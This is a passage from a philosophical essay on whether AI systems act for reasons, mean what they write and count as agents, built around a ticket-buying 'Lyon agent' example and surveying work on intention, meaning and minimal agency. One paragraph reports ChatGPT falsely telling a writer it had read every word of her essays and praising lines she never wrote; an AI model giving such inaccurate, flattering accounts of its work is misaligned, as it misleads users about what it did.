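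These models rationalise their answers in the everyday sense, so it is unclear what would rationalise them in Davidson's sense. They may still have had reasons. Davidson accepted that people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, as Speaks notes, and a model that adopts a user's answer may do so because it wants to agree with the user. The sentence "the coach arrives too late" in the Lyon agent's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of why it bought the train ticket. An experimenter could get better evidence by changing the sentence to say that the coach arrives at ten past eleven and letting the agent continue. If it still bought the train ticket, the original sentence was probably not why it did so.

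### Knowing what one is doing

For Anscombe, a system that has to work out what it did would lack practical knowledge of its action even if its reports were reliable. Practical knowledge does not come from observation. I have to look at the board to find out what you are writing on it, but not to find out what I am writing. She also borrowed from Aquinas the idea that such knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". If what I write doesn't match what I take myself to be writing, the mistake is in the writing, just as the shopper's mistake is in the basket.

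Davidson thought this requirement was too strong. He imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies but has no confidence that the tenth is coming out. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Anscombe's defenders reply that a man who can check the copies and press again may well know that he is making ten, while a man with only one try would owe too much to luck to have made them intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another case, which this reply doesn't answer. A man is filling a cistern and knows that several cisterns nearby are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be intact. He is filling it intentionally, though he can only say that he thinks he is.

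Davidson kept a weaker condition, that agents must know what they are doing under at least one description. The carbon copier at least knows that he is writing. Similarly, the Lyon agent need not know whether the payment will go through, as long as it knows that it is placing an order.

It is unclear whether the agent knows even this in the right way. Its earlier commands are part of the text it receives, so it can find out what it has done by reading, as anyone else could. Some philosophers think that people also infer what they are doing, very quickly and without noticing, from what they know of their own intentions. On that view the agent's position would be less unusual, but the agent would still need some access to its intentions besides the record of its commands.

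Jack Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He gave Claude models a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for a word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their answer. When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually replied that it was an accident. In other trials, he added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the answer, as if it had already been thinking of bread. The models then accepted the word as their own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so they were not judging by the text alone. They seem to have compared the word with earlier activations representing what they had been about to say.

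This ability was unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Later in 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues matched that rate with a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its success fell sharply when they asked the question differently, for instance as multiple choice.

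These failures matter little on Davidson's account, since a reason can cause an action even if the agent cannot report it reliably. They matter more on Anscombe's account, but so does the kind of success Lindsey found. Checking a word against a trace of an earlier state is a way of finding out what one meant to say, whereas practical knowledge is supposed to shape the action as it happens. The planned rhymes come closer to that, because the representation of "rabbit" set the standard that the rest of the line had to meet. But nobody has shown that the model knew it was aiming at "rabbit" in a sense that would let it answer Anscombe's question "Why?" halfway through the line.

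## Whether the text a chatbot produces amounts to saying something

Most people use AI systems only to ask questions and read the answers. Suppose the Lyon agent had no tools and could only write "The coach gets in too late, so take the train." At most, it could have advised the user. Whether it did is harder to judge than whether it bought a ticket, because a payment goes through whatever anyone meant by it, but words may not be advice unless someone meant them as advice.

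Philosophers call acts such as advising, asserting and promising speech acts. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) sets out J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker can do. Someone who utters "You should go" says that you should go, advises you to go in saying it, and may convince you to go by saying it. On Paul Grice's influential account, to inform someone of something, a speaker must intend the hearer to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. So although Davidson's man alerted a prowler without meaning to, he could not have informed the prowler of anything that way. Likewise, a chatbot with no such intentions would not inform anyone, even if people learned a great deal from it.

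A sentence can mean something that nobody meant by it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse instead. The nurse tests a patient at four and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence might mean that the coach gets in too late without the chatbot meaning anything by it.

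### The argument that chatbots' sentences mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even the sentence has a meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have these intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. They extend the point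 to all words, arguing that something about the speaker has to determine which conventions apply, because any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" means one thing in British English and another in Canadian English.

They don't require a speaker to think about conventions. The intention can be implicit, by which they mean only that an internal representation with the right content leads the speaker to say the words. Sita has one concept for the bat that is a mammal and another for the bat used in sports, and the first caused her to speak.

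Their argument for the second premise is partly about tokens. The software that prepares text for a model gives "bat" the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the baseball bat. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, and the same type of network can learn just as well from protein structures or brain scans. They conclude that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

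But the number is only the start of the processing. The network then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so its activations for "bat" in a sentence about caves differ from those in a sentence about cricket. Stone and Stojnić cite studies that found models distinguishing word senses in this way. If the activations for the mammal lead a model to write "bat", the model has much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. Drawing on the octopus argument, they could object that these activations represent only patterns in text. The second premise would then depend on what a model's internal states represent, which can't be determined from facts about tokens.

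### Borrowed words and slips of the tongue

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the idea that chatbots can say something by appealing to the language community their words come from. Suppose Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano on an unreliable website, where she reads that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false (Kurt Gödel proved it), but she says it about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model gets its words in the same way, since its training text consists of words people have already used to talk about things.

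Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also takes an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's view that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the last speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. They add that a general intention to use words as the community does would not be enough, because the community uses "bat" for two things and "Muhammad" for millions of people. If a model's "Muhammad" referred to whoever was the main source of the name in its training text, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score might be about Muhammad Ali.

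That is a good objection to a crude version of the view, on which a word's history alone determines its meaning and the rest of the conversation is irrelevant. Stone and Stojnić have a better reply. They argue that the first premise is false even of people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. The sentence is false, but the speaker never intended to use the word "rats", so no such intention can have given the word its meaning. In their view, which word a person utters depends on which item the speech system selects from that person's mental dictionary, and the word brings its usual meaning with it. This also explains the judgement about Sita, since she selected the word for the animal.

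Pronouns are a harder case. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention could settle which. Stone and Stojnić think rules of language settle more such cases than philosophers suppose. People hear a mistake in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", even when they know the speaker meant Thatcher, because the parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan. The example shows that a rule can override an intention, but not that rules will settle every case. Still, if nothing settles who "she" is, only sentences like that one are indeterminate, and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would still be true.

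Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an explanation of why chatbots' sentences seem meaningful. If an ant's trail in the sand spelled out a sentence about a bat, a passer-by would read it as one, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call the meaning the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can gain knowledge by supplying it. Their explanation is awkward when a chatbot gets something wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT links to her essays. It replied that it was reading every word, and it praised lines she had not written. The natural complaint is that these statements were false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to treat that complaint as part of the pretence, whereas Stone and Stojnić can take it literally. They need not call ChatGPT a liar, since a sentence can be false without anyone having meant to deceive.

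### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a machine without intentions could produce meaningful text. They start from Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written. They add that such a technology has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the resulting view bibliotechnism.

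Copied words keep their meaning. If a page of a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because that mark traces back to one the author made. But language models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before. If a program picks single words at random from its training text, each word is a copy and keeps its meaning, but if the program ever produced "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like one the wind had blown into the sand. A second program might take a real sentence and swap the name for another, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, so it must be meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald's explanation is that the second program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, so the copied words are meaningful as a whole.

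A chatbot has to preserve the *intelligibility* of its training text, meaning that someone could understand its output in line with the conventions of the language. Preserving grammar would not be enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Language models seem to pass this test, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would not if developers trained them on gibberish.

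Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistics. They argue that if a community spoke a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, a model trained on its writing would have the same weights and produce the same strings. That is probably true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the words meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful.

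Lederman and Mahowald find a more serious difficulty in names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the model drew them.

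Perhaps some other human intention gives the new name its reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* suggests the designers' intentions. A thermostat's display can state the temperature truly because people designed it to, and people designed chatbots to give true and relevant answers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model as a chatbot while another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could produce a name that referred. They argue that the name's reference can't depend on the user's intentions either, since a program that generated prompts at random might produce the same request. Readers' intentions don't give the name its reference either. If a species of frog came to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but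 the croak would not be a word.

The difficulty disappears if GPT-4 had a belief about who Robespierre was, wanted to do as the user asked, and intended to use "Marion Starlight" to refer to him. On the standard theory, people introduce names in this way. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count invented names as some evidence that models have attitudes, at least for anyone who accepts interpretationism. They also have some sympathy for the opposite response, that the text is mostly meaningful but the new name refers to nobody.

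Stone and Stojnić think the name can refer without any such intention. If a friend playing the same game has Paul Barras in mind but misremembers the history so badly that every fact given fits Robespierre, Stone and Stojnić hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This may show that a new name can refer to someone other than the person intended, but the friend did intend to name somebody, so it doesn't show that a name can refer without any intention. An intervention like the one on the Othello network could help. If swapping the model's representation of Robespierre for one of Danton halfway through the story changed the facts about Marion Starlight to fit Danton, then something in the model was connecting the name to a particular man.

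### Frankish's chat game

Even if a chatbot's sentences have meanings, it may have no reason to produce them. Frankish gives chatbots the benefit of the doubt by using Dennett's intentional stance as his standard. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a Balzac fan should visit to see where her favourite author married. The answers were all consistent with the first. Frankish argues that one could have predicted them only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac married in Berdychiv.

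However, a belief alone is not enough to make someone speak. People tell each other things because they want to inform, warn or persuade, and Frankish sees no grounds for ascribing these desires to a language model. On the intentional stance, a system's desires depend on its needs, and he thinks a chatbot has no needs that informing someone could meet. But without a desire to communicate, it is hard to see what motive a chatbot would have for saying anything.

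Frankish's solution is to ascribe just one desire to chatbots, the desire to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares this to a chess computer's desire to play chess. On this view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a good move. It did not assert anything, and chatbots never advise, warn or apologise.

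If Frankish is right, the reply about Balzac was still an action in Davidson's sense, because the desire to play and the belief about the move make up a primary reason. The reply was intentional under the description "making a move in the chat game", but it was not an act of informing, which requires a separate intention.

The weak point in Frankish's argument is the appeal to needs. A chatbot has no more need to play a game than to inform anyone, and Frankish ascribes the desire to play because it is the simplest one that predicts the replies. But if we can ascribe a desire because it predicts well, a lack of needs can't rule out the desire to inform. The two desires are also hard to tell apart in a system that only writes, because the rules of the game already require it to say true and relevant things.

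One could stop arguing about the word "assert". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) proposes that people who think chatbots assert things might settle for "quasi-assertion", which could be a perfectly human form of communication even if the system decides and intends nothing. Quasi-assertion may be enough for a theory of conversation, but anyone judging whether a system acted still has to find out whether it had an intention.

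### Starting from the answers

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, which they take to be obvious. They argue that anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions, and that anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals. Anything that reliably gives correct answers also knows things, and therefore believes them. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

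They offer these links as evidence, not definitions. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent is no reason to stop suspecting him. Similarly, they say, imaginary cases such as Searle's room show only that a system could answer questions without having a mind, not that ChatGPT lacks one.

A critic may accept that ChatGPT answers questions but attribute nothing more to it. Cappelen and Dever say such a critic can't explain why the answers keep being right. But bibliotechnism offers an explanation, at least for facts that many people have written down.

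They also consider whether their starting point begs the question, and admit that evidence can be too close to what it is supposed to prove. For example, a prosecutor can't offer as evidence for a murder charge that Jones murdered Smith with malice aforethought. They reply that no starting point would convince every sceptic, and that theirs is a reaction nearly everyone has before adopting a theory.

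Whether ChatGPT's answering questions shows that it performs speech acts depends on what "answers" means. In an undemanding sense, a departure board answers the question of which platform the Lyon train leaves from. ChatGPT certainly answers questions in this sense, but it doesn't follow that it performs speech acts, because the board performs none. Answering as a clerk does is a speech act, but whether ChatGPT answers in that sense is what is in dispute.

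The argument depends on whether people can tell, just by talking to it, that ChatGPT answers as a clerk does. Cappelen and Dever think they can. They estimate that people judge correctly whether something has a mind well over 99% of the time, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has one or that a neighbour lacks one. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, fooled people only briefly. They add that people stand by what they say about chatbots. Someone who calls a refrigerator angry will take it back when challenged, but someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get into London from Heathrow will insist that it did.

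People who stand by a claim show that they are sincere, but the claim may still be false. People's impressive record of recognizing minds comes mostly from easy cases. A mushroom picker who has never mistaken a mushroom for a stone may still be unable to tell an edible mushroom from a poisonous lookalike. Until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so people had little chance to learn whether they were detecting minds or just fluent speech. Cappelen and Dever answer that people readily see minds in fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But the author of a story decides which characters have minds, so readers don't risk being wrong.

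So the argument doesn't simply assume its conclusion, but its first premise supports that conclusion less than Cappelen and Dever think. The links they draw between attitudes are still useful as predictions that experimenters can test. If ChatGPT answers as a clerk does, its beliefs should affect what it does besides answering.

### "I will send it"

Suppose the user asks for her ticket by email, and a chatbot with no access to email replies "I will send it." If Stone and Stojnić are right, this sentence has its ordinary meaning and is false. It is less clear whether anyone made her a promise. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that apologising requires more than asserting does, including social standing and genuinely first-person attitudes. Promising seems to be similar, since whoever promises takes on a commitment. People can make promises they don't intend to keep, so the chatbot's inability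 to send anything doesn't settle whether it made a promise. But its later conduct can't show that it meant what it wrote, because after replying it does nothing until she writes again.

When a tool-using agent emails the ticket, the text it writes is a command to software. The email arrives whether or not the command means anything in English, and sending a file takes no intention to communicate. Someone could therefore hold that every sentence the agent writes is meaningless and still accept that it sent the ticket. As with the purchase, whether the sending was an action on Davidson's account depends on whether a primary reason caused it.

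The agent's actions are also evidence of whether it meant what it wrote. Frankish credits people with more than a desire to play the chat game because their talk fits in with the rest of their behaviour, and the game involves only language. Suppose the agent writes "I will send it", finds that the mail server has rejected the address, looks up the correct one and tries again. A desire to play the chat game would not explain the second attempt, so by Frankish's reasoning there is much more reason to think the agent meant what it wrote than to think the chatbot did. If the agent instead went on to another task and left the ticket unsent, "I will send it" was probably just a suitable way to end the reply.

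## Whether action can be defined without beliefs and desires

So far, we have judged whether the Lyon agent acted by asking whether a pro-attitude and a belief caused it to buy the ticket. But some philosophers deny that reasons are mental states, and others define action without mentioning reasons. If any of them are right, a machine might act without beliefs or desires, or might have both and still not act.

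### Reasons as facts

If you ask a traveller why she is taking the train, she will probably say that the coach gets in too late. Her answer states a fact about the coach, not about her own mind. The philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez take such answers literally. In their view, her reason is what she believes, not her state of believing it.

Dancy imagines a climber who thinks a cliff is crumbling. Normally, the climber's reason for staying off the cliff is that it is crumbling. But he might also realise that anyone who believed this would be nervous and likely to fall. The fact that he believes it then gives him another reason to stay off, which would hold even if the rock were sound. So people can act on facts about their own minds, though they rarely do.

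False beliefs are awkward for this view. Suppose the traveller takes the train because a booking site, showing last year's timetable, leads her to believe that the coach gets in too late. The coach now arrives at eleven, so it is not a fact that it gets in too late. Alvarez says that she acts on a merely apparent reason. Dancy says that she can act for the reason that the coach gets in too late even though it doesn't. On either account, we can't explain why she took the train without mentioning what she believed.

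A fact cannot influence someone who is unaware of it, and Dancy accepts that believing something is normally a condition for acting on it, though not part of the reason. He changes the role of desire more. On Davidson's account, the coach's arrival time gives the traveller no reason to take the train unless she wants to arrive by noon. For Dancy, the fact that she has an appointment can be a reason by itself, and wanting to get there is just being moved by such facts. If he is right, we have to find out whether the Lyon agent treats the user's appointment as a reason, but we don't have to find a separate desire in it.

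Treating a fact as a reason takes more than responding to it, since a thermostat responds to the fact that the room is cold and iron responds to the fact that the air is damp. If the agent treats the coach's arrival time as a reason, other facts should be able to cancel it. The arrival time should stop mattering, for example, if the user says that her appointment is now a video call. The arrival time should also affect the agent's other decisions. If she asks the agent to book lunch in Lyon with a colleague who is taking that coach, it should not reserve a table for half past twelve.

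Butlin's claim that some reinforcement-learning systems act on facts that favour their actions is close to this view. But he says the facts favour the actions given the systems' goals, which brings back something like a pro-attitude. Dung suggests that a system might also have to represent its reasons *as reasons*. That seems too strict. A small child who gives her biscuit to a crying friend does so because he is crying, even if she has no concept of a reason.

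### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt made a more radical proposal in "The Problem of Action" (1978), where he defined action as behaviour whose course is under an agent's guidance. Causal theories such as Davidson's distinguish actions from other movements by what happened beforehand, but Frankfurt thought the difference lay in what happens during the movement. An agent can guide a movement without constantly intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the wheel or the brake, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready to correct its course.

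This deals with the case of Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him drop his partner. He can't control his hands once they start to loosen, so he isn't guiding the movement and it doesn't count as an action, even though a suitable reason caused it.

Frankfurt also argued that action cannot depend on anything that spiders lack. A spider that runs across its web is doing something, whereas a spider that someone picks up and carries across is not. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, from a philosophy course, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

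1. There is a contrast between what a spider does and what merely happens to it.
2. The contrast is the same in human beings.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, or in human beings.

If spiders have no beliefs or pro-attitudes either, the argument counts equally against defining action by primary reasons.

The third premise is open to doubt. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers to research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way, which looks like the flexible pursuit of a goal. But the earlier lecture treats the second premise as the easiest to challenge. Perhaps spiders and people both guide their movements, but only people also act for reasons. In that case, Frankfurt has described something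 more basic than acting for reasons, which is Davidson's subject, and a machine could guide its movements without acting for reasons.

Guidance is also hard to define. The lecture points out that the structure of the web guides the spider's steps, and that if someone straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the bike guides your legs. Frankfurt must mean guidance by the agent, but then we need to know when guidance belongs to an agent. He didn't think that every self-correcting process in a person's body is something the person does. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades, but a mechanism in the eye guides them, not the person.

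The Lyon agent seems to guide its purchase, since it can stop and look at the coach again if the fare jumps to 90 euros before it pays. But if the payment software automatically resends any failed request, the resending is more like the widening of a pupil, because it would happen even if the user had just cancelled the trip. When the model itself decides whether to try again, it can take into account the deadline, the fare and everything else in the record. So there is a reasonable case that the run as a whole guides the purchase. A thermostat as a whole differs little from its mechanism, so it is unclear what guidance by the thermostat would add to guidance by its metal strip.

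### Minimal agency

Some researchers start with even simpler creatures than spiders. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, a paper from 2009, count a bacterium as an agent when it swims towards food. They set three conditions:

- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't depend on where an observer draws it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system adjusts how it and its surroundings affect each other, at least some of the time.
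- *Normativity*: it makes these adjustments according to a norm that it generates itself, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They illustrate the conditions with these cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
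| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts concern a particular interaction, so a person with Parkinson's disease is still an agent when she makes a cup of tea.

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Barandiaran and colleagues consider saying that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird uses very little energy and lets the wind carry it. They also consider statistical measures of which side influences the other more. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, and for most of the fall gravity dominates. So they propose a different test. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how the two interact. Then

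d*S*/d*t* = F<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = G<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*).

These equations treat the two sides alike, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry comes from a third equation,

Δ*p* = H<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*),

where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*. During some period *T*, the system's own state changes the terms of the interaction. The diver does this when she pushes off with her legs and so exchanges standing on rock for falling through air.

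In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going and would each run down without the others. The agent also adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, builds its membrane, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. Being alive is enough for agency on this definition, but it isn't necessary. They suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves in this way.

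Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that existing robots qualify as agents. We call a robot a single thing because its parts are fastened together and it does a job we find useful, so its boundary depends on us. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A robot's norms also usually come from outside it. They say that a system that merely optimises a function someone else has fixed should not even serve as a model of agency.

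In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar conclusion about language models. They argue that a language model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. They also argue that it generates no goals of its own, and that it only partly meets the asymmetry condition because it doesn't start and sustain its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". The point about activity is true of the weights, which stay the same whatever the model writes. It is less true of a run of the Lyon agent, since each command changes the record that determines what the agent does next. But the run doesn't keep itself going by buying the ticket, as a bacterium does by finding food, so it still doesn't meet the full definition.

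*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) argues that all AI systems meet the three conditions. An observer can tell a system apart from its surroundings by its hardware or software, and Longin thinks a program must be able to make this distinction itself to interact with anything. The system also uses computing resources and makes a statistical difference to its environment. Longin thinks it "trivially" satisfies the normativity condition because its programmers gave it a goal, such as minimising errors or maximising reward.

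But Longin's conditions are weaker than those of Barandiaran and colleagues. He tests asymmetry by energy and statistics, the two measures they considered and rejected. His argument about norms relies on goals that programmers supply, although he reports that the norms must come from the system. And a program can interact with its surroundings without distinguishing itself from them, as a thermostat does. So Longin shows that his conditions are easy to meet, but not that machines are minimal agents in the original sense.

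*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) takes a third position, that whether a system is an agent depends on a choice of reference frame. Nearly anything we might call an agent has several plausible boundaries. In some cases, a causal model contains an agent under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another. In the Lyon case, we could draw the boundary around the model, around the model and its software, or around both and the user. Barandiaran and colleagues can't entirely dismiss this, since they concede that modellers can often choose what to treat as a condition of the interaction and what to treat as a variable in it. But the choice of frame need not be arbitrary, because we will predict the purchase badly if our frame leaves out the record of the run.

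Minimal agency is a doubtful substitute for acting for a reason. A man who dives into a freezing river to save a stranger, expecting to drown, clearly acts for a reason, but it is hard to see which of his own processes the dive helps to maintain. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that it maintains his habits or his sense of who he is. But a man who had been a coward all his life might also dive in, and his dive would seem to go against both.

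### Scales and profiles of agency

Longin argues that no machine is an agent on the narrow view, which he takes from Davidson, and that every machine is one on the broad view of Barandiaran and colleagues. Since neither view can distinguish a humanoid robot from diagnostic software, he proposes a scale with levels in between. One candidate for such a level is a "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children can predict what people will do without fully understanding beliefs. A system at this level can tell what goal a movement serves and keep track of where someone last encountered an object.

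Both halves of Longin's charge are weak. Davidson's account excludes all machines only if no machine has beliefs and pro-attitudes. Longin relies on Searle's Chinese Room to show that none does, but Davidson himself saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think and act. The broad view includes all machines only if we accept Longin's weaker version of its conditions. His middle level is also odd, because an animal that lived alone and couldn't interpret others' movements could still look for food. The levels may still be useful even if the argument for them fails.

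Dung replaces the single scale with a profile. He rates systems on five dimensions and distinguishes a minimal level from higher ones. He doesn't rate a thermostat, but his definitions suggest the following scores for it and for the Lyon agent.

| Dimension | What the minimal level requires | Thermostat | Lyon agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for some state in many situations | Minimal | Probably high |
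| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour | Minimal | Low |
| Efficacy (direct impact) | Affecting the world without a person's mediation | High | Moderate |
| Long-term planning | Having learned to take steps for what they lead to | None | Above minimal |
| Acting for reasons | Beliefs, and probably reflection on reasons | None | Disputed |

The thermostat is minimally goal-directed because it keeps the room at one temperature even when someone opens a window. Dung counts a system as highly goal-directed only if it chooses as the model-based robot did, and so changes its behaviour as soon as an outcome loses its value. If the user writes that her appointment has moved to Marseille, the Lyon agent will probably stop looking at trains to Lyon straight away.

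Dung says ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until someone writes to it. The Lyon agent also waits for a request, though it then takes many steps without further requests. The thermostat turns on the heating at night without anyone asking, but it has learned nothing. It therefore doesn't reach the high level of autonomy, which also requires a system to rely more on learning than on what its designers built in.

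The thermostat's high efficacy score is the most surprising. Dung gives this score to systems that achieve their goals in the physical world without human help or monitoring, as a thermostat with a working boiler does. The Lyon agent can spend real money, but it works through other people's computers. If the user has to approve the payment, she is what Dung calls "in the loop", and the agent lacks even minimal efficacy for that purchase.

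The thermostat can't plan, since all its responses come from its design. The Lyon agent can put off paying until it has compared fares, and it has probably learned from training on long tasks that such steps help. The profile was meant to help answer whether the agent acts for reasons, but here it only restates the question. The agent may write "the coach is cheaper, but that doesn't matter if she misses the appointment", which looks like reflection on a reason, but what a model writes about its reasons is often unreliable.

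On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. So these scores don't show that the Lyon agent has more agency than a thermostat. Dung could accept this, because he wants comparisons on particular dimensions. But if someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat's efficacy falls to zero even though the thermostat hasn't changed. Dung similarly says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. Efficacy seems to measure how much a system's circumstances allow it to do, not whether what it does is action.

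Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) lists seven capacities instead of beliefs and desires: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle, has a little more, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents of a limited kind.

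In one of their examples, which is much like the Lyon agent, a user asks a system for a cinema ticket. It checks the listings and reviews, considers which films she has liked before, and buys a ticket. Chai and Railton note that people still set the goals of most such systems, while the systems choose the steps. They particularly emphasize learning from surprises. An agent acts on an expectation, sees what happens, and revises the expectation if it was wrong, so acting is also a way of finding things out.

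Chai and Railton's list doesn't mention beliefs, desires or reasons, but the capacities on it nearly amount to them. A system with the first four capacities represents its situation, has goals, uses both to assign a value to each available action, and chooses accordingly. This is very similar to the version of Davidson's theory that uses expected values. Their account is therefore better described as using undemanding notions of belief and desire than as doing without them.

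### Whether graded accounts change the subject

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that a system with some agent-like qualities differs in kind from an agent. They agree that many traditional definitions are too strict, since a requirement of beliefs and desires seems to them to exclude most animals. But they want to lower the threshold, not abolish it. In their view, an agent is something that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must also depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that an agent might result from combining the design of Smallville's characters with modules like Coscientist, in which a language model uses software tools to plan and run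 chemistry experiments.

They defend the threshold by appealing to how people treat agents. They argue that we rely on machines but don't trust them, and that if a language model were an agent like us, we could leave it unsupervised. This doesn't show that agency has a sharp boundary. People let a child start walking to school alone on a particular day, even though the child matured gradually. We also trust different people with different things.

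A better reason to think that graded accounts change the subject is that Davidson and Frankfurt were asking about particular events, such as whether someone fell on purpose or slipped. Even a person with the highest possible scores for planning and efficacy sometimes slips, so we can't tell from such scores whether the Lyon agent bought the ticket or the software's automatic retry did. A profile made up of these scores describes what kind of agent a system is, but someone who wants to know whether a particular purchase was an action still needs an account like Davidson's or Frankfurt's. This needn't make action all or nothing, if Dennett is right that having a reason is a matter of degree.

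### Weapons and the right reasons

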